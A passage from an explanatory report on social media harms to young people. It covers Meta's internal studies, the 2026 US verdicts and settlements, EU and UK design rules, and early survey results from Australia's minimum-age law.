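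The leaked files also described tests of single features. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a draft discussion paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs one such project from the documents. In Project Daisy, Facebook and Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on users' posts, to spare teenagers the stress of counting them and, the documents suggest, to improve the company's reputation. Wells and colleagues reported that the test did not change overall measures of wellbeing. The company later offered hidden likes as an option anyway. The finding was useful for anyone drafting a design rule, but regulators learned of it only through the leak.

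### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). American school districts disclosed the study in a court filing in November 2025. They say that Meta then called off further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee disagreed in private, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". The districts also accuse Meta of never disclosing the results and of lying to Congress about what it knew, according to Legal Reader's *Meta Ended Research After Participants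 Reported Less Depression, Anxiety Without Facebook* (2025).

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to the technology site HackerNoon. The objection is reasonable, because participants' expectations may have influenced their answers, as in the academic trials. But Meta could have tried a better method, and the school districts complain that it stopped researching the subject instead.

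Meta's record is more mixed than the filing implies. In the same year, it helped run the much larger trial by Allcott and colleagues, in which outside academics were free to publish a similar result. Project Mercury therefore adds little to what researchers now know about Facebook's effects, and matters more as evidence of what Meta had reason to believe in 2020.

The school districts' lawyers chose which passages to quote and had every reason to choose damaging ones. The Markup (2026) took a headline from one internal message, "we're basically pushers". Such a remark may help a jury judge what employees believed, but it can't be used to estimate an effect size. Meta tried to keep much of the evidence private, and the federal judge called the number of its sealing requests "shocking" and "ridiculous", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*.

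### Suing over design instead of content

Anyone who sues a social media company in the United States has to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a stranger posts a video that encourages self-harm and a child imitates it, the parents can sue the stranger but usually not the platform.

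The plaintiffs therefore target the company's own conduct. They argue that a company owes reasonable care to the people who use its product, and that it breaches this duty by building in features that it should know will lead children into compulsive use. They must also show that those features, and not just the posts, contributed to a particular child's illness. Most add a separate claim of failure to warn, arguing that the company knew of a risk and did not tell users or their parents. Internal research is especially valuable for this claim because it can show what the company knew and when.

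In 2021, a federal appeals court provided a model for claims about a platform's design in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and three young people died in a high-speed crash shortly after one of them opened it. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

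Design is harder to separate from content in a feed, which exists to display other people's posts. In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal cases, considered whether companies could fix each alleged defect without changing how they published users' posts. She allowed claims that they should have offered better parental controls, checked ages or made accounts easier to delete, because they could do these things without changing how they published posts. She blocked claims over endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the lack of default time limits, because fixing these would mean publishing fewer posts or different ones. But she let the plaintiffs argue that companies should have warned users of the known risks of their features.

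Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in charge of the California state cases, had taken a broader view a month earlier. She let negligence claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the features were addictive regardless of what the posts contained. That premise is open to doubt, since an endless feed would not be addictive without posts that interest people. Even so, a court can reasonably ask whether a different design would have done less harm with the same posts. New Mexico's lawyers relied more on content. They argued that Meta was responsible for the way its algorithms spread harmful material to children, according to The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*.

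### The trials of 2026

New Mexico's case against Meta produced the first verdict, on 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks (Lee, *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, 2026). The state accused Meta of misleading the public about sexual exploitation on its services and about the risks to teenagers' mental health. Jurors found that Meta had knowingly violated the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and set the total at $375 million. The state had asked for at least $2 billion (Washington Examiner, *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*). Meta said it would appeal. A judge then heard a second phase without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. In August the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people.

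A Los Angeles jury reached its verdict a day after the New Mexico jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named in court as Kaley G.M., had sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, but Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Jurors found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and had failed to warn users of the dangers. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that they awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. They added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

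Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", while Google said YouTube is a streaming platform and not a social media site (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and she refused in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026), and YouTube followed within a week.

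Kaley G.M.'s case was a bellwether, one of a few early trials that help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in November, brought by two teenagers who blamed heavy social media use for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. All four companies settled on confidential terms, Snap during jury selection (Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims*, 2026). Nearly 3,000 coordinated cases remain in California, and Kuhl has set the next trials for 16 March 2027 (Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*).

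School districts have their own claims in federal court. They argue that the companies' negligence left schools to deal with pupils who cannot stop using the apps, and that the result is a public nuisance. *Public Schools and Social Media Addiction* (Calvert, 2026) discusses both theories. The first district due for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract the effects on its pupils (Fortune, 2026). In May, a few weeks before the trial, the four companies settled for a reported $27 million, which is more than the district's annual budget of $22 million. The next trials, for districts in Tucson and Charleston, are due on 8 February 2027, according to K-12 Dive. About 1,200 other districts have filed cases. If each received the same amount as Breathitt County, the total would be about $32 billion, but the companies are not obliged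 to offer that amount again.

The largest payment came from a case that state governments brought. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data under COPPA, and four of them were also the first to try claims under their own consumer protection laws (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). Before the trial, the states estimated the possible penalties at $1.4 trillion and Meta estimated them at $4 million. Gonzalez Rogers called the first figure "unreasonable" and said the second was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*. The estimates differ by a factor of 350,000, which suggests there is little agreement on how to price this kind of harm.

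The trial opened on 18 August and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day.

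Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Under the judge's 2023 ruling, injured users could not obtain these changes through their design claims. Meta must also hide like counts from under-18s, although doing so made no measurable difference to wellbeing in its own test. Negotiators can agree on a remedy without showing that it works, and hiding like counts may turn out to be mostly symbolic.

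### What a verdict says about causation

A civil jury decides whether one plaintiff's claim is more likely true than not. In Los Angeles, jurors found that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley G.M., which does not mean it was the only or main cause (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). They heard her and her therapist describe her compulsive use and her distress about her appearance. Two jurors favoured the defence, but the verdict did not have to be unanimous, according to TechYes (2026). Nobody asked the jurors to estimate how many other users the apps had harmed, or by how much.

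The earlier example of a slow harm shows how much the two questions can differ. In that example, the product raised the share of children beyond the line for serious trouble from 2.28% to 2.56%. About 11% of the children beyond the line would not be there without the product, but nobody can tell which ones. If one of the children beyond the line sues and the jurors have only these statistics, they should find for the company, because there is an 89% chance that the child would have been over the line anyway. They should do the same in every other child's case, even though the product has pushed 28,000 children over the line. A plaintiff could win on statistics alone only if the product more than doubled the risk.

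Plaintiffs win with evidence about themselves, such as messages, medical records and testimony. People with unusually strong evidence are more likely to sue and to find a lawyer, so a verdict in their favour is a poor guide to how a product affects the average user. A verdict for the company is no better, because a product can harm many people even if none of them can prove their own case.

The New Mexico verdict is even weaker evidence about average effects, because a company can mislead the public about a risk of any size. At $5,000 per violation, the $375 million penalty corresponds to 75,000 breaches of consumer law, not 75,000 children who fell ill. According to Newsday (2026), one juror said she thought each child was worth the maximum penalty, which is more a moral judgement than a measurement.

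Meta's argument from population data is not strong either. Meta points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 15.4% in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This counts against blaming social media for most of the earlier rise in depression. But many other things changed after 2021, including the end of pandemic restrictions, so the fall does not show that the products are harmless.

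### A legal right to the data

Lawsuits are a slow way to get evidence out of a company. The results of Project Mercury took five years to become public, and each settlement before trial reduces the chance that more documents will come out in open court. Meta's settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor with access to raw data and internal documents, but the auditor's job is to check whether Meta keeps its promises. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. The settlement also sets up a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific American.

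Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal route to data held by services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts on open pages. To get internal data, they need a regulator's approval and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Researchers from outside the EU can apply, but every project must concern risks within the EU or the measures companies take against them.

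Researchers apply for internal data to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The Commission's detailed rules mention the results of tests on new features among the data researchers can request, so a European academic could in principle ask for the results of a future test like Project Daisy.

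Researchers have been able to request internal data under the law only since 29 October 2025, more than three years after it passed, so studies that use this data are probably still at an early stage. The right to public data is older, but companies have resisted it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and that December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

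Some of the law's limits would remain even if every company cooperated. Researchers can request existing data but cannot make a company run an experiment, so a company that would rather not know the answer can avoid testing. Usage logs don't measure depression, so to study mental health, researchers would have to survey teenagers, get their consent and link the answers to their accounts. A new service can also stay below the threshold of 45 million users during the years when it would be easiest to change.

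## Rules on how platforms are designed

A design rule is a law about how a service works, such as its default settings or how it picks what to show next, rather than what people say on it. The American lawsuits seek similar changes, but only after someone has been harmed. A design rule applies to every user from the start, and nobody has to prove an individual injury. It also suits a government that is unsure how much harm there is. If a law switches off autoplay for teenagers and autoplay turns out to be harmless, they will have had to make a few extra taps, and legislators can repeal the law.

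### The features in dispute

Infinite scroll keeps loading posts so that the user never reaches the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Critics say both features remove the pauses in which a person might decide to stop. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive behaviour. A rule against autoplay can keep it off unless the user turns it on. Infinite scroll is harder to replace, though an app could add a "show more" button or stop the feed after a set time.

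Some notifications tell a user that a friend has written. Companies send others, at times they choose, to bring back users who have been away. The main complaints are lost sleep and interrupted lessons, so rules tend to stop notifications at night or during school hours.

Ranking by engagement means that an app predicts how a particular user will react to each video and shows the highest-scoring videos first. Real systems use many signals, but suppose, with invented figures, that an app scores videos by the chance that a girl will watch to the end minus the chance that she will press "not interested". A dieting video with chances of 60% and 5% scores 0.55 and ranks above a cooking video with 40% and 1%, which scores 0.39. The dieting video can rank first even if she dislikes it, as long as she is likely to keep watching, and once she has watched it, the app will predict that she will watch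 another. If the app counted "not interested" ten times as heavily, the scores would be 0.10 and 0.30, and the cooking video would rank first. A rule can require this sort of reweighting or ban personalised ranking for minors altogether.

Most people never change a default, so a service that makes new accounts public will have many children with public accounts. Strangers can see a child's photos and friends, and can message her if her inbox is open. An adult looking for victims can contact hundreds of children this way. Rules therefore require services to make children's accounts private and to allow messages only from people the child has accepted.

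Grooming and blackmail have identifiable victims and culprits, so the case for private accounts does not depend on the dispute over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The case against infinite scroll, autoplay, late-night notifications and ranking by engagement rests mostly on that dispute, because the harms these features are said to cause appear slowly.

### Britain's Children's Code and Online Safety Act

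The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code under a 2018 law and gave companies until 2 September 2021 to comply. Its 15 standards include high privacy settings by default, location tracking off by default, and no nudging of children to weaken their own privacy. The code covers any online service that under-18s are likely to use. A company that does not know its users' ages must either find out or apply the standards to everyone, so it gains nothing by not asking, unlike under COPPA. But the code is based on data protection law, so it applies to a feature only if that feature uses children's personal data.

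Just before the deadline, companies made several of the changes that campaigners wanted. In July and August 2021, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17, and TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, later counted 128 changes to child safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The companies announced 42 of these changes in 2021, more than in any other year.

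The timing is fairly good evidence that the code changed the products, though American politicians were also pressing the companies then. It doesn't show that children became better off. The companies introduced many of the changes worldwide, which may have helped children elsewhere but left researchers without a comparison group. If YouTube had turned off autoplay only in Britain, researchers could have compared British teenagers with French ones. The changes also don't reach children who say they are adults. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found in 2022 that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over.

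The UK Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and its child safety duties took effect in July 2025. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to children, keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders away from them, and reduce their exposure to other harmful material such as bullying. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Under Ofcom's codes of practice, services with risky recommendation systems should filter harmful posts out of children's feeds, and services with a high risk of grooming should stop strangers from messaging children.

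Most of these rules regulate design as a way of controlling content. A company must consider features that affect how much children use its service. The Act gives autoplay as an example but does not require companies to switch it off. An endless feed of harmless videos that keeps a child awake until 2 a.m. is therefore largely outside the Act's main duties.

### The Digital Services Act and the TikTok case

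The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with design more directly. Article 28 requires platforms open to minors, except those run by small firms, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that because this requirement is vague, the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines in July 2025. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark for compliance, according to the National Law Review.

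Under the guidelines, platforms should turn off autoplay and push notifications by default for minors, and should always turn off notifications during core sleep hours. They should not expose minors to features aimed mainly at engagement, such as endless scrolling or notifications timed to regain their attention (discussed in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…*, 2026). According to the European Commission, platforms should also turn off read receipts and streaks, which reward users for contacting each other every day. The Commission also says recommendations should give more weight to what children say they want than to how they behave. By default, children should be able to interact only with accounts they have accepted. *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, calls the default settings "excellent".

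Services above the DSA's threshold of 45 million users have further duties. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their design each year, including risks to users' mental wellbeing, and Article 35 requires them to take effective steps to reduce those risks. The Commission first applied these duties to compulsive use in April 2024, when it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. It opened the case because TikTok had launched the app in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards scheme from the EU.

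The case against the main TikTok app, which about 170 million people in the EU use, began in February 2024 and has moved much more slowly. On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, breached the Act. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It also said that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

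In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook. It asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and objected that teenagers could easily dismiss the time limits Meta turns on for them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). That month it also accused TikTok of failing to protect minors from risks such as cyberbullying and predatory behaviour (MediaPost, *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

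A further finding, on 6 November, concerned "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed shows more and more sad videos to someone who watches them. Dittmer (2026) points out in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that Amnesty International had documented the pattern in two studies. The complaint is a small-scale version of the problem with slow harm, since each video may comply with TikTok's rules and the damage comes from the sequence. TikTok tries to break up such sequences, and in its 2025 risk report it lowered its rating for the broader category of risk from medium-high to medium after taking its safeguards into account. But Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that part of the evidence for the lower rating was the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules. That number doesn't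 measure how often teenagers see one permitted video after another on the same theme.

The Commission now wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The German group counts this as the fifth preliminary finding in the case. TikTok could face a fine of about €10 billion, but the Commission has yet to issue a final decision on the app's design. Until then, TikTok can keep its feed as it is. The Commission could order interim measures if it saw a risk of serious damage to users, but it has not done so.

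### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would extend design rules to adults and to businesses of every size. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the EU KIDS Act, a September proposal on children, are the first to put the term "addictive design" into the operative text of EU legislation.

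Consumer law normally protects people when they buy something, so it fits free apps poorly. The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would therefore treat the choice to keep using a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could then break the law by manipulating people into staying longer, even if it sold them nothing. Article 17 lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use. Services would have to let users disable any feature if this effect was intended or reasonably foreseeable (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). The maximum fine would be 6% of worldwide turnover.

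The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default for everyone. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law. Her worry seems justified, because the Commission's own complaint about TikTok and Meta is that tools that depend on users' effort do not work. It is also odd that the Commission asked Meta in July to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, but declined in November to ask the same of everyone.

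None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

### American bills and state laws

The United States has no federal design rule. The best-known proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger bill. That version would give platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent certain harms to under-17s, including eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, sexual exploitation and compulsive use. Platforms would have to give minors the most protective settings by default, with limits on features such as autoplay and on messages from strangers, and let them opt out of personalised recommendations.

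Civil liberties groups object that a duty to prevent depression would in effect regulate content, because the easiest way for platforms to comply is to hide posts on upsetting or controversial subjects, including posts that help people. The bill's sponsors reply that the duty covers only design features and that minors could still search for anything. The House's rival package has no duty of care.

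Some states have gone ahead with narrower laws. In 2024 New York and California both barred companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define this, with some exceptions, as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Companies can still show teenagers a chronological feed of the accounts they follow. Both states also restrict notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., and California adds school hours. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after she finalises them. California's law requires companies to estimate users' ages from January 2027, and a federal appeals court let most of it stand in 2025. Vermont and Nebraska passed broader design codes in 2025, and Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s. Technology companies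 have challenged several such laws as restrictions on free speech.

### Whether design changes reduce use or harm

Design changes can reduce use, although the effect varies a lot. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Brennan Schaffner and colleagues found that turning off autoplay shortened viewing sessions and reduced daily viewing. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, as part of the 2020 US election research project that also produced the large trial on those platforms. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. On both platforms, users with the chronological feed also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, so a ban on personalised ranking has drawbacks too.

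Reminders seem to do little. When TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes of use, teenagers' average daily time fell from 108.5 minutes to about 107, according to internal documents made public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky. This supports the Commission's view that prompts are too easy to dismiss. It also suggests that a rule should specify what a break has to achieve, since a company can comply with a vaguer rule by adding another prompt.

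There is much less evidence about harm, perhaps because the effects of design rules would be hard to detect. Leaving Facebook improved people's mood by only 0.060 SD in the 2020 trial. If a design rule cut time on Facebook by a fifth, and the benefit were proportional, mood would improve by 0.012 SD. Researchers would need about 109,000 people in each group to detect that, according to the sample-size formula. The benefit may well not be proportional, because an hour at 1 a.m. probably harms a teenager more than an hour after school. A rule on night-time notifications could then do more good than its effect on total use suggests, and researchers could look for that benefit in sleep, which is easier to measure than depression.

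### Proving that a design is addictive

Doctors have no agreed diagnosis of social media addiction. The World Health Organization's manual of diseases recognises gaming disorder, but neither it nor the American psychiatric manual has an equivalent for social media. Carolina Are, a researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether "addictive" is the right word.

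The Commission's indicators, night-time use and how often people open the app, are easy to collect but do not separate compulsion from popularity. A teenager may open a messaging app 50 times a day because her friends keep writing to her. A better test, used by economists, is whether people use a product more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some smartphone users to cut back for a few weeks and found that they still used their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests habit. Other participants were given a tool to limit their future use and set limits that restricted it, which suggests a problem with self-control. The economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. A company could run the same test with and without autoplay to see how much of the extra viewing its users would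 rather have avoided.

New York and California define an addictive feed by how it chooses posts, so an inspector only has to establish that, not whether people use the feed compulsively. The drawback is that the definition covers personalised feeds that nobody uses compulsively and leaves out endless feeds that show posts in chronological order.

The DSA instead puts part of the burden of proof on the company. The Commission can find TikTok in breach for assessing its risks badly, without first proving that the app has made anyone ill. The Commission probably has to show more than that to justify a particular remedy. The Act refers to "serious negative consequences" for a person's wellbeing, and its preamble refers to designs that may "cause" or "stimulate" addiction. A court could read this wording as requiring a link between one feature and serious harm, which would be hard to show if several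 features each contribute a little.

### The companies' objections

Companies say they already offer time limits and parental controls, and that families should decide how to use them. But companies tend to report how many people use these tools rather than what the tools achieve, as Isola observes of TikTok. Companies also say that people enjoy autoplay and personalised feeds. Many clearly do, though participants in the Netflix experiment were divided on whether autoplay was worth having. If autoplay is off by default, anyone who likes it can turn it back on. Among people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features, but this group is unlikely to represent satisfied users.

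The objection most likely to succeed in court is that companies could not have known what the law required. Julian Morgan, who supports action against these features, makes this argument in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The DSA does not define addictive design or mention autoplay, and a fine is lawful only if the rule behind it was clear enough to follow. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular systemic risks but has published none on addictive design. Its guidelines on minors do cover autoplay, which weakens the objection for teenagers' accounts. But those guidelines rest on Article 28, which concerns minors, and the Commission wants changes for adults as well.

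Morgan suspects the Commission is opening a negotiation. In its case against X, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, it would reach a final decision on TikTok in the middle of 2027, and appeals would then take years. Meta or TikTok could end its case sooner by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did over its rewards scheme. Teenagers would then get a different feed years earlier, but no court would have decided whether the Commission had the power to demand it.

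## Australia's minimum age of 16 and its first results

Australia has tried to keep children off social media rather than regulate its design. Its minimum age rule, which took effect on 10 December 2025, bars children under 16 from holding accounts. No country had tried such a rule before, so Australia offers the first evidence of what happens when a government acts on social media before researchers agree about the harm.

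### What the law requires

The law's central duty is that a company "must take reasonable steps to prevent age-restricted users having accounts" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Children and parents face no penalty. Unlike COPPA, the law gives parents no way to consent on a child's behalf. A court could at first fine a company up to A$49.5 million, and the maximum had risen to A$54.6 million by July 2026, according to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions*.

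eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, considers ten well-known services to be covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It told the owners of Discord, Roblox, WhatsApp and YouTube Kids, among others, that it thinks the rule does not apply to them (eSafety (2025) listed them shortly before the start date). These are only the regulator's opinions, and a court would have the last word. In March 2026 the communications minister added further criteria to the definition, in order to aim the rule at services with addictive or otherwise harmful design.

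The law restricts accounts, not viewing, so a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. eSafety justifies this by citing the pressures children face while logged in. That makes sense for streaks and notifications, which depend on an account, but less so for autoplay, which also works without one.

### How the law passed

Parliament considered and passed the bill within November 2024, after a short public consultation. The Senate approved it by 34 votes to 19 (The Washington Times, 2024). Both main parties supported it, and the opposition had promised a limit of 16 that June, as its communications spokesman points out (Coleman, in *Social Media Age Limit Laws Pass Parliament*). Among the smaller parties, one senator questioned whether enforcement would work and others called the bill overreach, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*.

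Michelle Rowland, then the communications minister, told Parliament that nearly two thirds of Australians aged 14 to 17 had seen extremely harmful material online, such as posts about drug abuse or self-harm. More than 140 academics had already signed an open letter that called an age limit too blunt an instrument. Critics also complained of a "lack of evidence underpinning the legislation", a phrase Mumbrella used as a headline.

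Rowland's figure is a reason to worry about harmful posts, but it provides little evidence about whether closing accounts would help, since children can see many of the same posts without an account. The critics were right that no study had tested a national age limit, but no study could have, because no country had one.

### Checking ages

The rule depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age. A company can infer age from a user's interests and networks, estimate it from a face or voice, or verify it from a document such as a passport. The Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age fact sheet* (2026) encourages companies to combine these methods and says nobody will have to use government ID. eSafety has told companies that asking for a date of birth is not enough on its own. But its guidance sets no legally enforceable standard of accuracy and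 does not require companies to recheck every user, according to Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages*.

A government trial in 2025 concluded that the technology can be private, robust and effective if companies deploy it properly. But even a good age estimate will misjudge many people close to the limit. As an invented example, suppose a face scan is right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of two years. If it admits everyone it judges to be 16 or over, it will admit 40% of children aged 15 and a half and 16% of 14-year-olds, and wrongly reject 31% of 17-year-olds. A company could instead admit only people the scan judges to be 18 or over and ask the rest for more proof. The scan alone would then admit only 11% of those aged 15 and a half, but 69% of 17-year-olds would have to prove their age another way.

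*Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Meta also uses AI to search posts and profiles for clues to users' ages, such as birthday parties and school grades. Meta would prefer Apple and Google to establish age once, in the operating system or app store. That would spare users repeated checks and move much of the work to other companies.

### The three-month survey

eSafety is evaluating the rule with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025, before the rule began, they surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. In March and April 2026 they went back to 1,021 of these pairs. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on the 803 children who were still under 16.

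| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before the rule | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Have an account on at least one covered service | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a covered service in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Use messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Say most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Have a parent unaware of their social media use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

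Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use barely fell. About 37% of all the children had an account both before and after, or roughly seven in ten of those who started with one. Another 13% lost or gave up all their accounts, but most of them kept using the services without one. For example, the share with a TikTok account fell from 28.2% to 21.7%, but the share using TikTok fell only from 35.8% to 34.6%.

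Of the children who still had an account, 50.2% said that a service had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another answer, given by 37.1%, was that their account listed their age as 16 or above, and 18.2% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 10.9% said a parent had helped them get around the rule, and 7.4% had used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. Children could choose more than one answer, and the two most common answers may overlap, because a company has less reason to check the age of a user who claims to be 17. False birthdays, which COPPA encouraged, are therefore still a problem under the Australian law, even though it was written partly to avoid them.

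eSafety blames the companies for putting age checks into practice badly. As the regulator that may take them to court, it is not a neutral judge of this, although outside academics reviewed the report. The children's answers do support it. If getting around the rule took effort, more of them would presumably have needed a VPN or a parent.

The increase in unaware parents is an early sign of a drawback. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose by ten percentage points. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may be hiding their use, and some parents may assume that the law has dealt with it. In either case, a child who gets into trouble online may find it harder to ask for help.

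Children also used messaging apps and online games more often than before, and more of them used Pinterest, which eSafety did not consider subject to the minimum age. Their use of AI chatbots and AI companions did not change significantly, but so few children left social media that the survey was a weak test of whether children would replace it with chatbots.

### Why the figures disagree

In a BMJ study led by Courtney Barnes (Switzer's *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media*), University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 in New South Wales just before the rule took effect and again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using covered services, most through their own accounts, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. About two thirds of these users had encountered a sophisticated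 age check, says the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making.

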